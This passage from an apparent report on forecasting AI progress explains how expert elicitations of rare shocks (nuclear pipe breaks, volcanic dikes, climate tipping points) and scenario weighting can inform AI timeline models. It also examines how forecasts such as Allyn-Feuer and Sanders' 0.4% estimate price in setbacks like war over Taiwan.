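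The twelve experts in the elicitation were also told to ignore earthquakes, because their effect varies so much between sites. In separate work, the NRC put the chance of a large break caused by an earthquake at around one in a million a year or less. That could still be more than thirty times the experts' mean for the largest break, so earthquakes may account for most of the total risk.

### From the experts to the plant models

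The NRC's simulation models of American nuclear plants start from an event such as a pipe break and calculate the chance that the safety systems fail to contain it. Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, explain how to put the elicited frequencies into these models. They interpolated between the experts' break sizes to get frequencies for the models' small, medium and large breaks, then fitted a gamma distribution to each frequency.

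This is the gamma-Poisson model described earlier, with an expert prior. For small breaks in pressurised-water reactors, the prior was equivalent to observing 0.382 breaks (a) in 195 years of reactor operation (b), a mean of about 1 in 510 a year. In the four years after the elicitation, American plants added 252 years of operation without a small break. Adding those years to b lowered the mean to 0.382/447, or 1 in 1,170 a year.

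The same four years lowered the mean for medium breaks by only 11%, because they added 252 years of operation to a prior equivalent to 1,999. The value of b determines how quickly new data moves a modeller away from the experts' estimate. A modeller who asks experts on an AI treaty only for a mean has no basis for choosing b, so there is good reason to ask for a range as well.

The new mean frequency of medium breaks in pressurised-water reactors was 3.4 times higher than the 1999 figure, while the mean for large breaks was about half its 1999 figure. A plant model multiplies these frequencies by the chance that the safety systems fail, so the calculated risk from each kind of break changes by the same factor as its frequency.

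Eide and colleagues also tried defining large breaks as starting at 3 inches instead of 6. This made the estimated frequency of large breaks 6.6 times higher, although no expert's opinion had changed. The definition of a Taiwan conflict could easily affect its estimated probability as much.

### Volcanoes and buried waste

The US Department of Energy planned to bury highly radioactive waste in tunnels inside Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Volcanoes have erupted in the region on and off for 11 million years, according to *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*. The department worried that a dike, a sheet of magma that rises through cracks in the rock, could cut through the tunnels and destroy the waste containers.

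In 1995 and 1996, ten experts on volcanoes estimated how often this would happen. The Civilian Radioactive Waste Management System's *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives a simple formula behind their various methods:

ν = (N/T) × (a/A)

Here ν is the yearly rate at which dikes hit the repository, N is the number of volcanic events in a region over T years, and A is the region's area. The target area, a, is larger than the repository because a dike can extend some distance from the centre of the event. For example, suppose a region of 3,000 square kilometres had eight events in 5 million years, and the target area is 30 square kilometres. The region has 1.6 events per million years, each with a 1% chance of hitting the repository, so ν is 1.6 in 100 million a year.

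The experts disagreed about which region to use, how far back to look and what to count as one event, so each had their own logic tree, which branches at every uncertain choice and gives each branch a weight. A computer then calculated the rate for every combination of branches, according to the Civilian Radioactive Waste Management System. If an expert in the example gave a 30% weight to the possibility that all eight events belong to a zone of only 1,000 square kilometres around the site, the expected rate would rise from 1.6 to 2.6 in 100 million. Choosing a region is another case of the reference class problem, but a logic tree lets an expert use several classes at once.

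*Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada* reports that the combined distribution ran from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million a year, with a mean of 1.6 in 100 million, or about 1 in 60 million. As a rough check on the upper end, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3 in 10 million a year, because the mountain's rock is nearly 13 million years old and geologists have found no dikes in it at the repository site.

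US rules allowed the simulation of the repository to ignore events with a chance below 1 in 100 million a year. The mean of the experts' distribution was slightly above that threshold, so the simulation had to include dikes. Part of the distribution lay below the threshold, and using a lower summary figure, such as the median, might have allowed the simulation to leave out volcanoes altogether.

Over 10,000 years the chance of a dike hitting the repository is 0.016%, so a thousand ordinary simulation runs would most likely contain none. The analysts instead simulated a dike hitting the repository, then weighted the resulting radiation dose by the probability of the dike. Despite their low probability, dikes were among the largest contributors to the average long-term dose in the safety case that the department submitted in 2008. The same method works for a very rare shock to AI progress.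 The modeller runs the simulation once with the shock and once without, then averages the two results, weighting each by its probability.

The experts had allowed for a few volcanoes buried under sediment near the mountain. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* describes an aeromagnetic survey, completed soon afterwards in 1999, that found signs of possible others. In the example above, five more events would raise the rate from 1.6 to 2.6 in 100 million, and fifteen more would raise it to 4.6. Because the rate came from a formula that included the number of events, anyone could estimate how the survey's findings might change it. If an expert gives an AI treaty a 3% chance and can't explain how she got there, other people can't estimate in this way how new data would change her figure.

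### Forecasts that came due

Nobody will ever know whether the estimate of 1.6 in 100 million was right, but the forecasts for the Caribbean island of Montserrat covered only the coming months or year. After the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting there in 1995, scientists advised the authorities through repeated elicitations that used Cooke's classical model. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) gives an example in which experts estimated the probability that, under the conditions at the time, the first significant development within a year would be a return of flowing lava. Their pooled estimate was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. Such distributions went into a Monte Carlo simulation of casualties, which showed how the risk to residents changed under different evacuation plans.

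Aspinall scored 110 of the forecasts with the Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecasts' Brier score to the score from always quoting the event's past frequency. For example, if an event happened in a fifth of past periods and that frequency continues, always saying 20% gives a Brier score of 0.16, so forecasts that score 0.12 have a skill score of 0.25. A positive skill score means that the experts improved on the past frequency, which they did in 84 of the 110 cases and in 61 of the 75 on which lives depended.

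This is better evidence than most elicitations have, but the 110 forecasts are far from independent because they all concern one volcano watched by much the same group of people. The volcano also showed warning signs. Aspinall built a network of probabilities in which the chance of a renewed eruption rose from 23% to 42% when instruments showed high gas output and swelling deep underground, and to 63% when they also detected low-frequency earthquakes.

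### Climate tipping points

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes in ways that are hard to reverse. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 scientists about five such changes: a collapse of the Atlantic current that warms Europe, the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the death of much of the Amazon rainforest, and a lasting shift in the El Niño cycle. The scientists gave a lower and an upper probability for each change at different levels of warming, and many of the ranges were wide.

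Kriegler and colleagues calculated a conservative lower bound for the chance of triggering at least one of the five tipping points, rather than combining the experts' answers into a single best estimate. The bound was 16% for warming of 2 to 4°C above the level in 2000 and 56% for more than 4°C. If those chances are spread over two centuries, the conversion formula gives hazard rates of 0.09% and 0.41% a year.

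Lontzek, Cai, Judd and Lenton (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points indicates the need for strict climate policy*, added hazards of this kind to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. The chance of tipping each year rises with temperature, and the damage builds up gradually after the threshold is crossed. They used the model to calculate the carbon tax that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage. The possibility of tipping raised today's best tax by about 50% under cautious assumptions about the damage, and by more than 200% for a fast and severe tipping event.

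The tax rises so much because emissions affect the hazard rate. Suppose the rate is 0.1% a year for each degree of warming. Over a century, the chance of tipping is 26% at 3°C and 22% at 2.5°C, so a policy that avoids half a degree of warming lowers the risk by about four percentage points. If the rate were constant, cutting emissions couldn't make tipping less likely, and the shock would give little reason for a higher tax. Modellers face the same choice when they study how policy affects the chance of a war or a halt to AI training, because using a constant hazard rate means assuming that policy has no effect on that chance.

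Tipping points can also trigger one another. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016) modelled all five with interactions based on the scientists' judgements, and the cost to society of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from $15 to $116.

Critics object more to the damage estimates than to the hazard rates. The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that the damage estimates in models such as DICE have no theoretical or empirical foundation, and that the models are of no use for analyzing a climate catastrophe. His criticism is probably too harsh on the physical side of the models, but it is hard to rebut on the economic side. No one has measured what a country loses when an ice sheet collapses, and in Lontzek and colleagues' work, the increase was 50% or 200% depending on the assumed speed and severity of the damage.

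A later estimate was much lower than the nearly eightfold rise in the 2016 model. Dietz and colleagues (2021) combined published models of eight tipping points and found that together the tipping points raised the cost of emissions by about 25%, with roughly a 10% chance of more than doubling it. Estimates of how much a shock matters can therefore differ widely even among models that include it.

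Some scientists refuse to give such probabilities. Aspinall quotes a 2005 survey on rapid climate change in which many of those invited declined, preferring to wait for the output of future climate models. But leaving tipping points out of an economic model amounts to judging their probability to be zero, which is almost certainly worse than using an expert's estimate.

### What the experts had to go on

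In each of these cases, the experts had related events to study and some knowledge of how those events lead to the one in question. Forecasters of political decisions and research breakthroughs have some related events to study, but they know very little about how those events lead to the decision or breakthrough.

| Shock | Related events on record | What connects them to the shock |
|---|---|---|
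| Break of the largest pipe | cracks, leaks and small breaks | how steel fractures |
| Dike through the repository | past eruptions nearby | geometry, and the spacing of eruptions |
| Loss of an ice sheet | retreats of ice in past warm periods | the physics of ice and oceans |
| War over Taiwan | military crises and blockades elsewhere | the choices of a few leaders |
| International halt to AI training | bills, treaties on other technologies, voluntary pauses | bargaining between governments |
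| Research breakthrough | smaller advances | mostly unknown |

Leaders, unlike cracks in a pipe, react to forecasts and to one another, so a modeller can learn much less from a count of past crises than from a count of leaks.

Decomposition still helps a forecaster think about political shocks, but it adds little data. Suppose she splits a halt to AI training into a serious AI accident (30% within ten years), negotiations if there is an accident (20%) and a binding agreement if there are negotiations (10%). The product is 0.6%. All three numbers are guesses, and if each could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. The estimate also leaves out a halt without an accident, just as the count of leaks missed the burst at Surry.

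Ratio questions have a similar problem. An engineer can compare a 30-inch pipe with a 10-inch pipe made of the same steel. An arms control expert could say how many times less likely an AI treaty is than a ban on some new weapon, but the two differ in so many ways that the ratio may be no easier to judge than the treaty's probability.

Experts may not even know whether a breakthrough is possible. The same problem affected another of Aspinall's cases, in which a panel estimated how common a newly reported virus called XMRV was in the general population. The panel's members had first been tested on how well they judged uncertainty, and their weighted estimate for the United States was 1 in 279 adults. Other researchers later showed that the virus was a laboratory contaminant, so the true figure was presumably zero. Test questions like Cooke's can't reveal that a whole field has made the same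 mistake.

The effect of a political shock is the one part that can be estimated from physical evidence. If a war closed Taiwan's chip factories, the time needed to replace them would depend on machinery, buildings and trained staff, and engineers can estimate it from factories already built. A modeller can therefore get the size and length of the shock from engineers, and use political judgement only for the yearly chance of such a war.

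## Should scenarios be given weights or left conditional?

A modeller can describe a few possible futures, called scenarios, instead of estimating a yearly chance for each shock. For example, a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips in one scenario, while AI progress continues undisturbed in another. She can then give each scenario a probability, called its weight. To get a single forecast, she multiplies the chance of reaching the milestone in each scenario by that scenario's weight and adds the results. Without weights, she has several conditional forecasts, each of which applies only if its scenario happens.

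### Sets that can and cannot take weights

Weights have to add up to 100%, which makes sense only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive (no two can happen together) and exhaustive (they cover every possibility). Suppose a modeller gives 10% to a war over Taiwan, 5% to a legal halt to AI training and 85% to undisturbed progress. Her scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, because a war and a halt could both happen, and they aren't exhaustive, because they leave out futures such as one in which investors lose interest in AI.

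Published AI scenarios often fail these conditions because they were written for a different purpose. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures for officials to test policies against. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office says the five are not mutually exclusive, because the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. "Slow Burn" therefore has no well-defined probability unless the forecaster first specifies how much of it must happen for it to count.

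The five scenarios don't cover every possibility either. For the original version in 2023, the office took five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, leaving out eight other coherent scenarios.

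A modeller could still adapt this work to use weights. The office groups its scenarios by whether AI in 2030 outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. If she drew exact boundaries between these levels, every future would fall into one of them, and she could give each level a probability. She would need separate probabilities for everything else in the scenarios, such as job losses and international cooperation.

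For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) chose nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions agree to binding limits on AI development. The questions have 512 possible combinations of answers, and exactly one will turn out to be true, so CFG could have given each combination a weight. CFG then discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

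Some of the futures CFG discarded could easily happen. It left out one in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy. If a reader gave the remaining scenarios weights that added up to 100%, that omitted future would get a probability of zero. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

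Calling a scenario "plausible" leaves its probability unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four classes of scenario for 2030, developed by the OECD, and calls them all plausible. In one, progress stalls because of diminishing returns, a shortage of computing resources, a fall in investment or a lack of breakthroughs. A reader who gives this a 2% chance and one who gives it a 50% chance could both call it plausible.

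### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate scientists argued about this in 2001. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. Their authors declined to say which scenarios were more likely. Together with climate models, the scenarios implied warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century.

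Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in the journal Nature that policymakers couldn't use such a wide range without knowing how likely its different parts were. Societies might adapt to 1.4°C of warming, but 5.8°C could be catastrophic, so how much to spend on prevention depends on the probability of the higher figures. He also thought people would supply their own probabilities if the IPCC gave none. He trusted the scenario writers to estimate these, however subjectively, more than he trusted interest groups, which could pick whichever scenario suited them.

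Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, disagreed. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. They saw the scenarios as answers to "what if" questions about societies that develop in different ways. They feared that attaching probabilities would replace real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

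Readers soon did what Schneider had predicted. Later in 2001, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. With equal weights, the probability of each type of outcome depends on how many scenarios of that type happen to be written. If one of four scenarios has high emissions, high emissions get a probability of 25%. Splitting that scenario into two versions raises the probability to 40%, although nobody has learned anything about emissions.

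Some researchers went further and treated the highest scenario in a later set as "business as usual". In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this practice in Nature because the scenario had become increasingly implausible.

Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that no experiment could produce the weights, but their standard would also rule out a probability for a war over Taiwan, or for any other event without a record of similar cases. Their position is stronger when the readers' choices determine which scenario happens. A government deciding whether to tax carbon needs to know what would happen with and without the tax, not how likely it is to introduce one.

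Their objection has returned in debates about AI. The Government Office for Science says that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that probabilities of human extinction from AI mislead policymakers, who are used to numbers from a validated method. But it limits this claim to extinction and supports quantitative forecasting in general.

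### Weights from judgement and surveys

The simplest way to set weights is for the forecaster to choose them. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. She didn't know how much compute this would take, so she used six comparisons with the human brain, the genome or evolution, called "biological anchors", and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right.

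| Biological anchor | Cotra's weight in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Training a network comparable to the brain, on tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
| The same, on tasks with slower feedback | 30% |
| The same, on tasks with very slow feedback | 15% |
| Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution | 10% |

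The remaining 10% allowed for the possibility that none of the anchors was adequate. The weights matter because the anchors are so far apart. Cotra's basic figure is about 10⁴¹ operations for evolution and about 10²⁴ for one human childhood. Her median date was around 2050. Those weights are now mainly of historical interest, because both compute and algorithms improved faster than she had assumed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that updated versions of such models give central estimates around 2030.

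The AI Futures Project also weights forecasting methods rather than scenarios. In August 2026, each of its three forecasters chose weights for three ways of estimating when Automated Coder would arrive, based on coding uplift, the leading AI company's revenue and time horizons. The group gave uplift the most weight. For Kokotajlo, all three methods produced nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the inputs to all three. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced them.

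Surveys can replace one person's judgement with that of many. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked experts about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the average answers as 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

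These figures are experts' forecasts of how panelists would judge the scenarios, although they look like scenario weights. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, then reported the answers as probabilities.

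The difference matters most for unlikely scenarios. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 5% chance. She expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her answer to the institute's question is then 13%:

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 10% = 13%

Another criticism in the post is that even the slowest scenario involves very fast progress. The set is still exhaustive, because the question is which scenario matches best, and "slow" is the best match for anything slower. But a modeller can't use the 28% to estimate the chance of a halt, since that figure covers both complete stagnation and quite impressive progress.

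An average also hides disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026) reported that the panel had also forecast when the rapid scenario would arrive. A forecast of the arrival date is more useful to a modeller than a predicted share of votes because it gives a probability of arrival by each year.

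In another survey, summarised in Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to give probabilities for three scenarios and forecast economic growth in each one. Superforecasters put more weight on slower progress than the AI experts did. All the groups expected almost no extra growth from slow progress and only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year from moderate progress. Readers who disagree with the scenario weights can replace them and keep the growth forecasts.

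### Reweighting the runs

Forecasters who already have a simulation can also set weights by adjusting its runs. Suppose the model gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving by 2030, and the forecaster believes 60%. She could give the runs new weights that match her belief, but many different sets of weights would do so. The method of minimum relative entropy chooses the set that changes the original weights least. It measures the change with this formula:

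D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the original weight of run i (1/N if all N runs are equally likely), and pᵢ is its new weight. The relative entropy D is zero if no weight changes and grows as the new weights move away from the old ones.

If the belief is about the probability of a group of runs, every run in the group gets the same factor, which is the group's new probability divided by its old one. Giving two runs in the group different factors would increase D without satisfying the belief any better.

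If the belief concerns an average, the factor varies smoothly from run to run:

pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(θxᵢ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", xᵢ is the run's arrival time, and θ (theta) is a number chosen to give the weighted runs the required average. In the earlier example with equal odds of arrival after 1, 3, 6 or 13 years, the average is 5.75 years. If a forecaster believes the average should be 7 years, θ is about 0.056, and the weights change from 25% each to 18.5%, 20.7%, 24.5% and 36.3%. She could also reach 7 years by moving about 10 percentage points from the earliest date to the latest, but D would then be 0.045 instead of 0.036.

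Brendan Halstead's forecast in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update is a good case to work through. With his inputs, the model gave Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. If we take "nearly 90%" as exactly 90%, the smallest reweighting that matches his two beliefs is:

| Arrival of Automated Coder | Model | Halstead | Weight of each run |
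|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Later or never | 10% | 20% | 2 |

With a thousand runs, 700 count as 600, the next 200 are unchanged, and the last 100 count as 200. The weight on the late runs is sensitive to rounding. If the model's second figure was 88% before rounding, the late runs get a weight of 1.67 instead of 2, and the middle runs get 1.11 instead of 1.

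Halstead gave reasons for adjusting the model toward both earlier and later dates. Early tests suggested that AI was already about as good as human experts at choosing which research to pursue, at least on tasks with checkable answers, which supported an earlier date. But progress might slow if AI systems' alignment or the quality of their reasoning improved more slowly than their technical skill. He also thought the median should be later to allow for unknown problems with the model.

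Reweighting can't add a kind of future that the simulation left out. If no run contains a war over Taiwan, the late runs are late for other reasons, such as slow research. Doubling their weight makes both a late date and slow research more likely. In a real war, research methods might keep improving while chips were scarce, and AI might advance very quickly once supply recovered.

Rare shocks cause a related problem. If only ten of a thousand runs contain the shock and the forecaster wants to give it a 20% chance, each of those ten must get twenty times its original weight. A fifth of her forecast then depends on ten runs, and she would do better to simulate more futures with the shock.

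Halstead also changed the runs themselves. He was forecasting the time between Automated Coder and an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model doesn't include AI speeding up the design and production of chips, which could shorten this period. He therefore capped each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal chances of each. A twelve-year run could thus become two, five or ten years long, or stay at twelve.

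He says that including faster chip development would make periods of more than five years "quite unlikely". His random limits remove only half of them, because runs with a ten-year limit or no limit can still have them. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum length, to allow for research steps that can't happen in parallel. Finally, he weighted the runs to match his adjusted dates for Automated Coder.

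His colleague Eli Lifland had made similar adjustments eight months earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he moved the median date for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th-percentile date from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He noted that choosing a later date than the model's had worked well for him before, when he chose 2030 for a similar milestone although the group's earlier model gave December 2028.

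But Lifland made the later stages faster. He raised the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. Reweighting the runs to match would give those that take less than a year a weight of 1.15, those that take one to three years 1.76, and longer ones 0.70. The middle group gains most because he expected automated chip production and wider economic automation to help where software improvements alone weren't enough.

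These are all-things-considered forecasts, and their advantage is that readers can see both the model's output and the author's changes. But one successful correction is weak evidence that the next will help. It is also unclear how much the dates in December 2025 allowed for political shocks. The project's supplementary material implied that they did, but the group later admitted that it had hardly thought about this and that some of its forecasters had assumed the opposite.

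### Leaving the forecast conditional

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made all its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as technically feasible. The group assumed, for example, that no government would intervene to slow AI down. It considered this approach more informative than trying to allow for various degrees of slowdown.

There is a good case for leaving scenarios conditional. Legislators deciding whether to restrict AI training want to know what will happen if they don't. If a forecast includes a 25% chance that they will restrict it, it is partly a forecast of their own decision. The Government Office for Science similarly leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that officials can test policies against them. Also, people who understand AI research may know little about Congress or the Chinese leadership, and a conditional forecast keeps their technical judgement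 separate from their political guesses.

But most readers can't choose whether a slowdown happens. A university planning its courses for 2030 needs to know the overall chance that Automated Coder will have arrived by then, taking into account what might happen in Taiwan or Washington. If a forecast gives 60% conditional on no slowdown, the university can conclude only that the overall chance is probably no higher than 60%.

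Stating a probability for the omitted shocks would narrow this considerably. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a serious slowdown before 2030, and that a slowdown is equally likely whether the technology is advancing quickly or slowly. The 75% of futures without one then contribute 45 percentage points (0.75 × 60%), so the overall chance is between 45% and 60%. If Automated Coder has a 20% chance of arriving despite a slowdown, the total is 50%:

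0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

A slowdown is probably more likely when AI is advancing quickly, which lowers the total further. Suppose AI advances quickly in half of all futures, with an 80% chance of producing Automated Coder by 2030, and slowly in the other half, with a 40% chance. Without intervention, the average is 60%, as before. Now suppose governments slow AI in half of the fast futures and none of the slow ones, and the chance falls to 20% where they do. The overall chance is then 45% instead of 50%, because the slowdowns occur where the milestone was most likely.

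In this example, "60% if there is no slowdown" can also mean two things. If governments were unable to intervene, the chance would be 60%. But among the futures in which they don't intervene, it is only 53%, because most of those futures are slow ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts. People usually want to know what effect a decision would have, but a conditional probability can also reflect the circumstances that led to the decision. A model that leaves out slowdowns estimates the 60% figure, and its authors should say so.

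Conditions also tend to disappear when people repeat a forecast. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Kokotajlo as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The quoted sentence doesn't say that the date assumes no slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz includes the condition in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He puts the chance that an AI able to automate all AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and he adds that action by AI companies or governments would lengthen the timelines.

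The condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible is already false if Anthropic's six-week postponement of training counts as a slowdown. A forecaster should therefore publish the conditional forecast with a probability that the condition will fail, and say how large a slowdown would count as failure.

In a review published in April 2026 by RAND, an American policy research organisation, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They note that defence planners prepare for a Taiwan crisis without first agreeing on its probability. They also recommend asking conditional questions, such as how forecast dates would change under different investment or diplomatic decisions, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance alone whether a policy would change it. Language models drafted most of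 the review's text, and the human authors checked and revised it.

This advice is sensible for preparations that are useful in every scenario, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. But the review applies it unevenly. It largely assumes that present trends will continue, and it doesn't develop a scenario in which those trends end, although it lists regulation, tighter credit and compute shortages among the things that could end them.

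Sarma and colleagues also discuss policies that make sense only if advanced AI arrives soon. A government can't decide on these without judging how likely that is, though a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose a measure would prevent £20 billion of damage if Automated Coder arrives before 2030 and would otherwise be useless. If it costs £1 billion, it is worth buying at any probability above 5%, so the government doesn't need to settle whether the chance is 45% or 60%. If it costs £10 billion, the threshold is 50%, so the conditional forecast of 60% would justify the measure but the 45% that allows for a slowdown would not.

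## What setbacks have AI forecasts included, and with what numbers?

Few AI forecasts give a probability for any particular setback. Kwa's model holds compute to a fixed path, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows AI down. A detailed exception is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay written for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave separate probabilities for regulation, war, pandemics and other setbacks, and arrived at a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by then between about 10% and 45%.

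### The 0.4% estimate

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and that companies have deployed at scale. It splits the arrival of such AI by 2043 into ten steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps succeed.

Five of the steps are technical. Researchers have to invent the algorithms (60%) and find a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%). The cost of running the AI has to fall below $25 an hour (16%), companies have to build cheap and capable robots (60%), and the production of chips and electricity has to grow enormously (46%). The product of these five probabilities is 1.1%.

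The other five steps are setbacks to avoid:

| Setback | Chance of avoiding it | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | judgement |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | judgement |
| War | 70% | other people's forecasts, adjusted by judgement |
| Pandemic | 90% | historical trends and expert forecasts |
| Economic depression | 95% | one case in about 200 years |

The product here is 38%, so the setbacks cut the estimate from 1.1% to 0.4%, a factor of about 2.7. The technical steps cut it by a factor of 94. The final figure is therefore low mainly because of the technical steps, especially the 16%, which depends on a high estimate of how much computation a human brain performs.

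Each setback figure combines the chance of the event with the chance that it causes a long enough delay:

chance of avoiding derailment = 1 − P(event) × P(delay past 2043, given the event)

The second probability depends on how long before the deadline AGI would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably do so in the last five years, so a delay of a few years could easily push it past the deadline. When they repeated the exercise for 2100, the chance of avoiding all five setbacks rose from 38% to 72%, because AGI could then arrive decades late and still meet the deadline. They also advise readers who expect AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce the setback figures substantially, so a modeller whose median is 2030 would need a figure for war well below their 30%.

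### How they got 30% for war

The calculation starts with a forecast from July 2021. Six superforecasters gave a median probability of 14% to a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths in the next five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended this to 15 years by assuming a constant risk. The chance of escaping a conflict is then 86% in each five-year period, which gives:

1 − 0.86³ = 36%

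They compared this with two other sources. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40% chance of an invasion by 2035. Annual polls of international relations experts led to a figure of 71% over 15 years, but that figure is doubtful because the calculation treats the share of experts who predicted a conflict in the coming year, between 6% and 11%, as the probability of a conflict.

They leaned toward the lower forecasts, perhaps 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war, because they had lived through about 35 years of relative peace. They then settled on a 40% chance of severe war, explaining that progress toward AGI would give other countries a reason to attack the leading country. They describe this adjustment as substantial, but if the two risks are independent, 30% and 10% give a 37% chance of at least one war, so AI adds only three percentage points. The adjustment is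 larger only if the two wars mostly overlap.

Finally, they gave a severe war a 75% chance of delaying AGI past the deadline, and 40% × 75% is 30%.

The constant rate is a weak point, for the reason Johnston gave about nuclear war. If the superforecasters' 14% reflected equal odds of no risk and a 28% risk per five years, the 15-year figure would be 31%, not 36%. The events also don't match, because a clash at sea could kill 100 people without affecting any chip factories, whereas the 75% assumes a war that stops production for years. The mismatch may not have changed the result much, since the Metaculus forecast of 40% was for an actual invasion. The superforecasters' five years ended in July 2026 without a conflict that deadly. That was the more likely outcome under a 14% forecast, so it is little evidence of whether 14% was right.

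### Setbacks with and without a frequency

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that only the Great Depression clearly slowed American technology, with patent applications falling by more than 40%. One such event in about 200 years gives a probability of 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over 20 years. They assumed that half of all depressions would delay AGI enough to matter, which leaves a 5% chance of such a delay and a 95% chance of avoiding one. The estimate relies on a single event, but it is not very sensitive to the assumed frequency. If depressions were twice as frequent, the chance of avoiding a delay would fall from 95% to 91%.

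One forecast of AGI by 2043 used a published extrapolation of past epidemics, which gives about a 1% chance each year of a natural pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza, or 18% by 2043. The forecast gave only a 5% chance that such a pandemic would delay AGI past 2043, because vaccines might arrive quickly, the delay might be short, or AGI might come first. For engineered pandemics, which have no comparable record, it drew on expert forecasts that implied a risk of 2% to 6%, and again used 5%.

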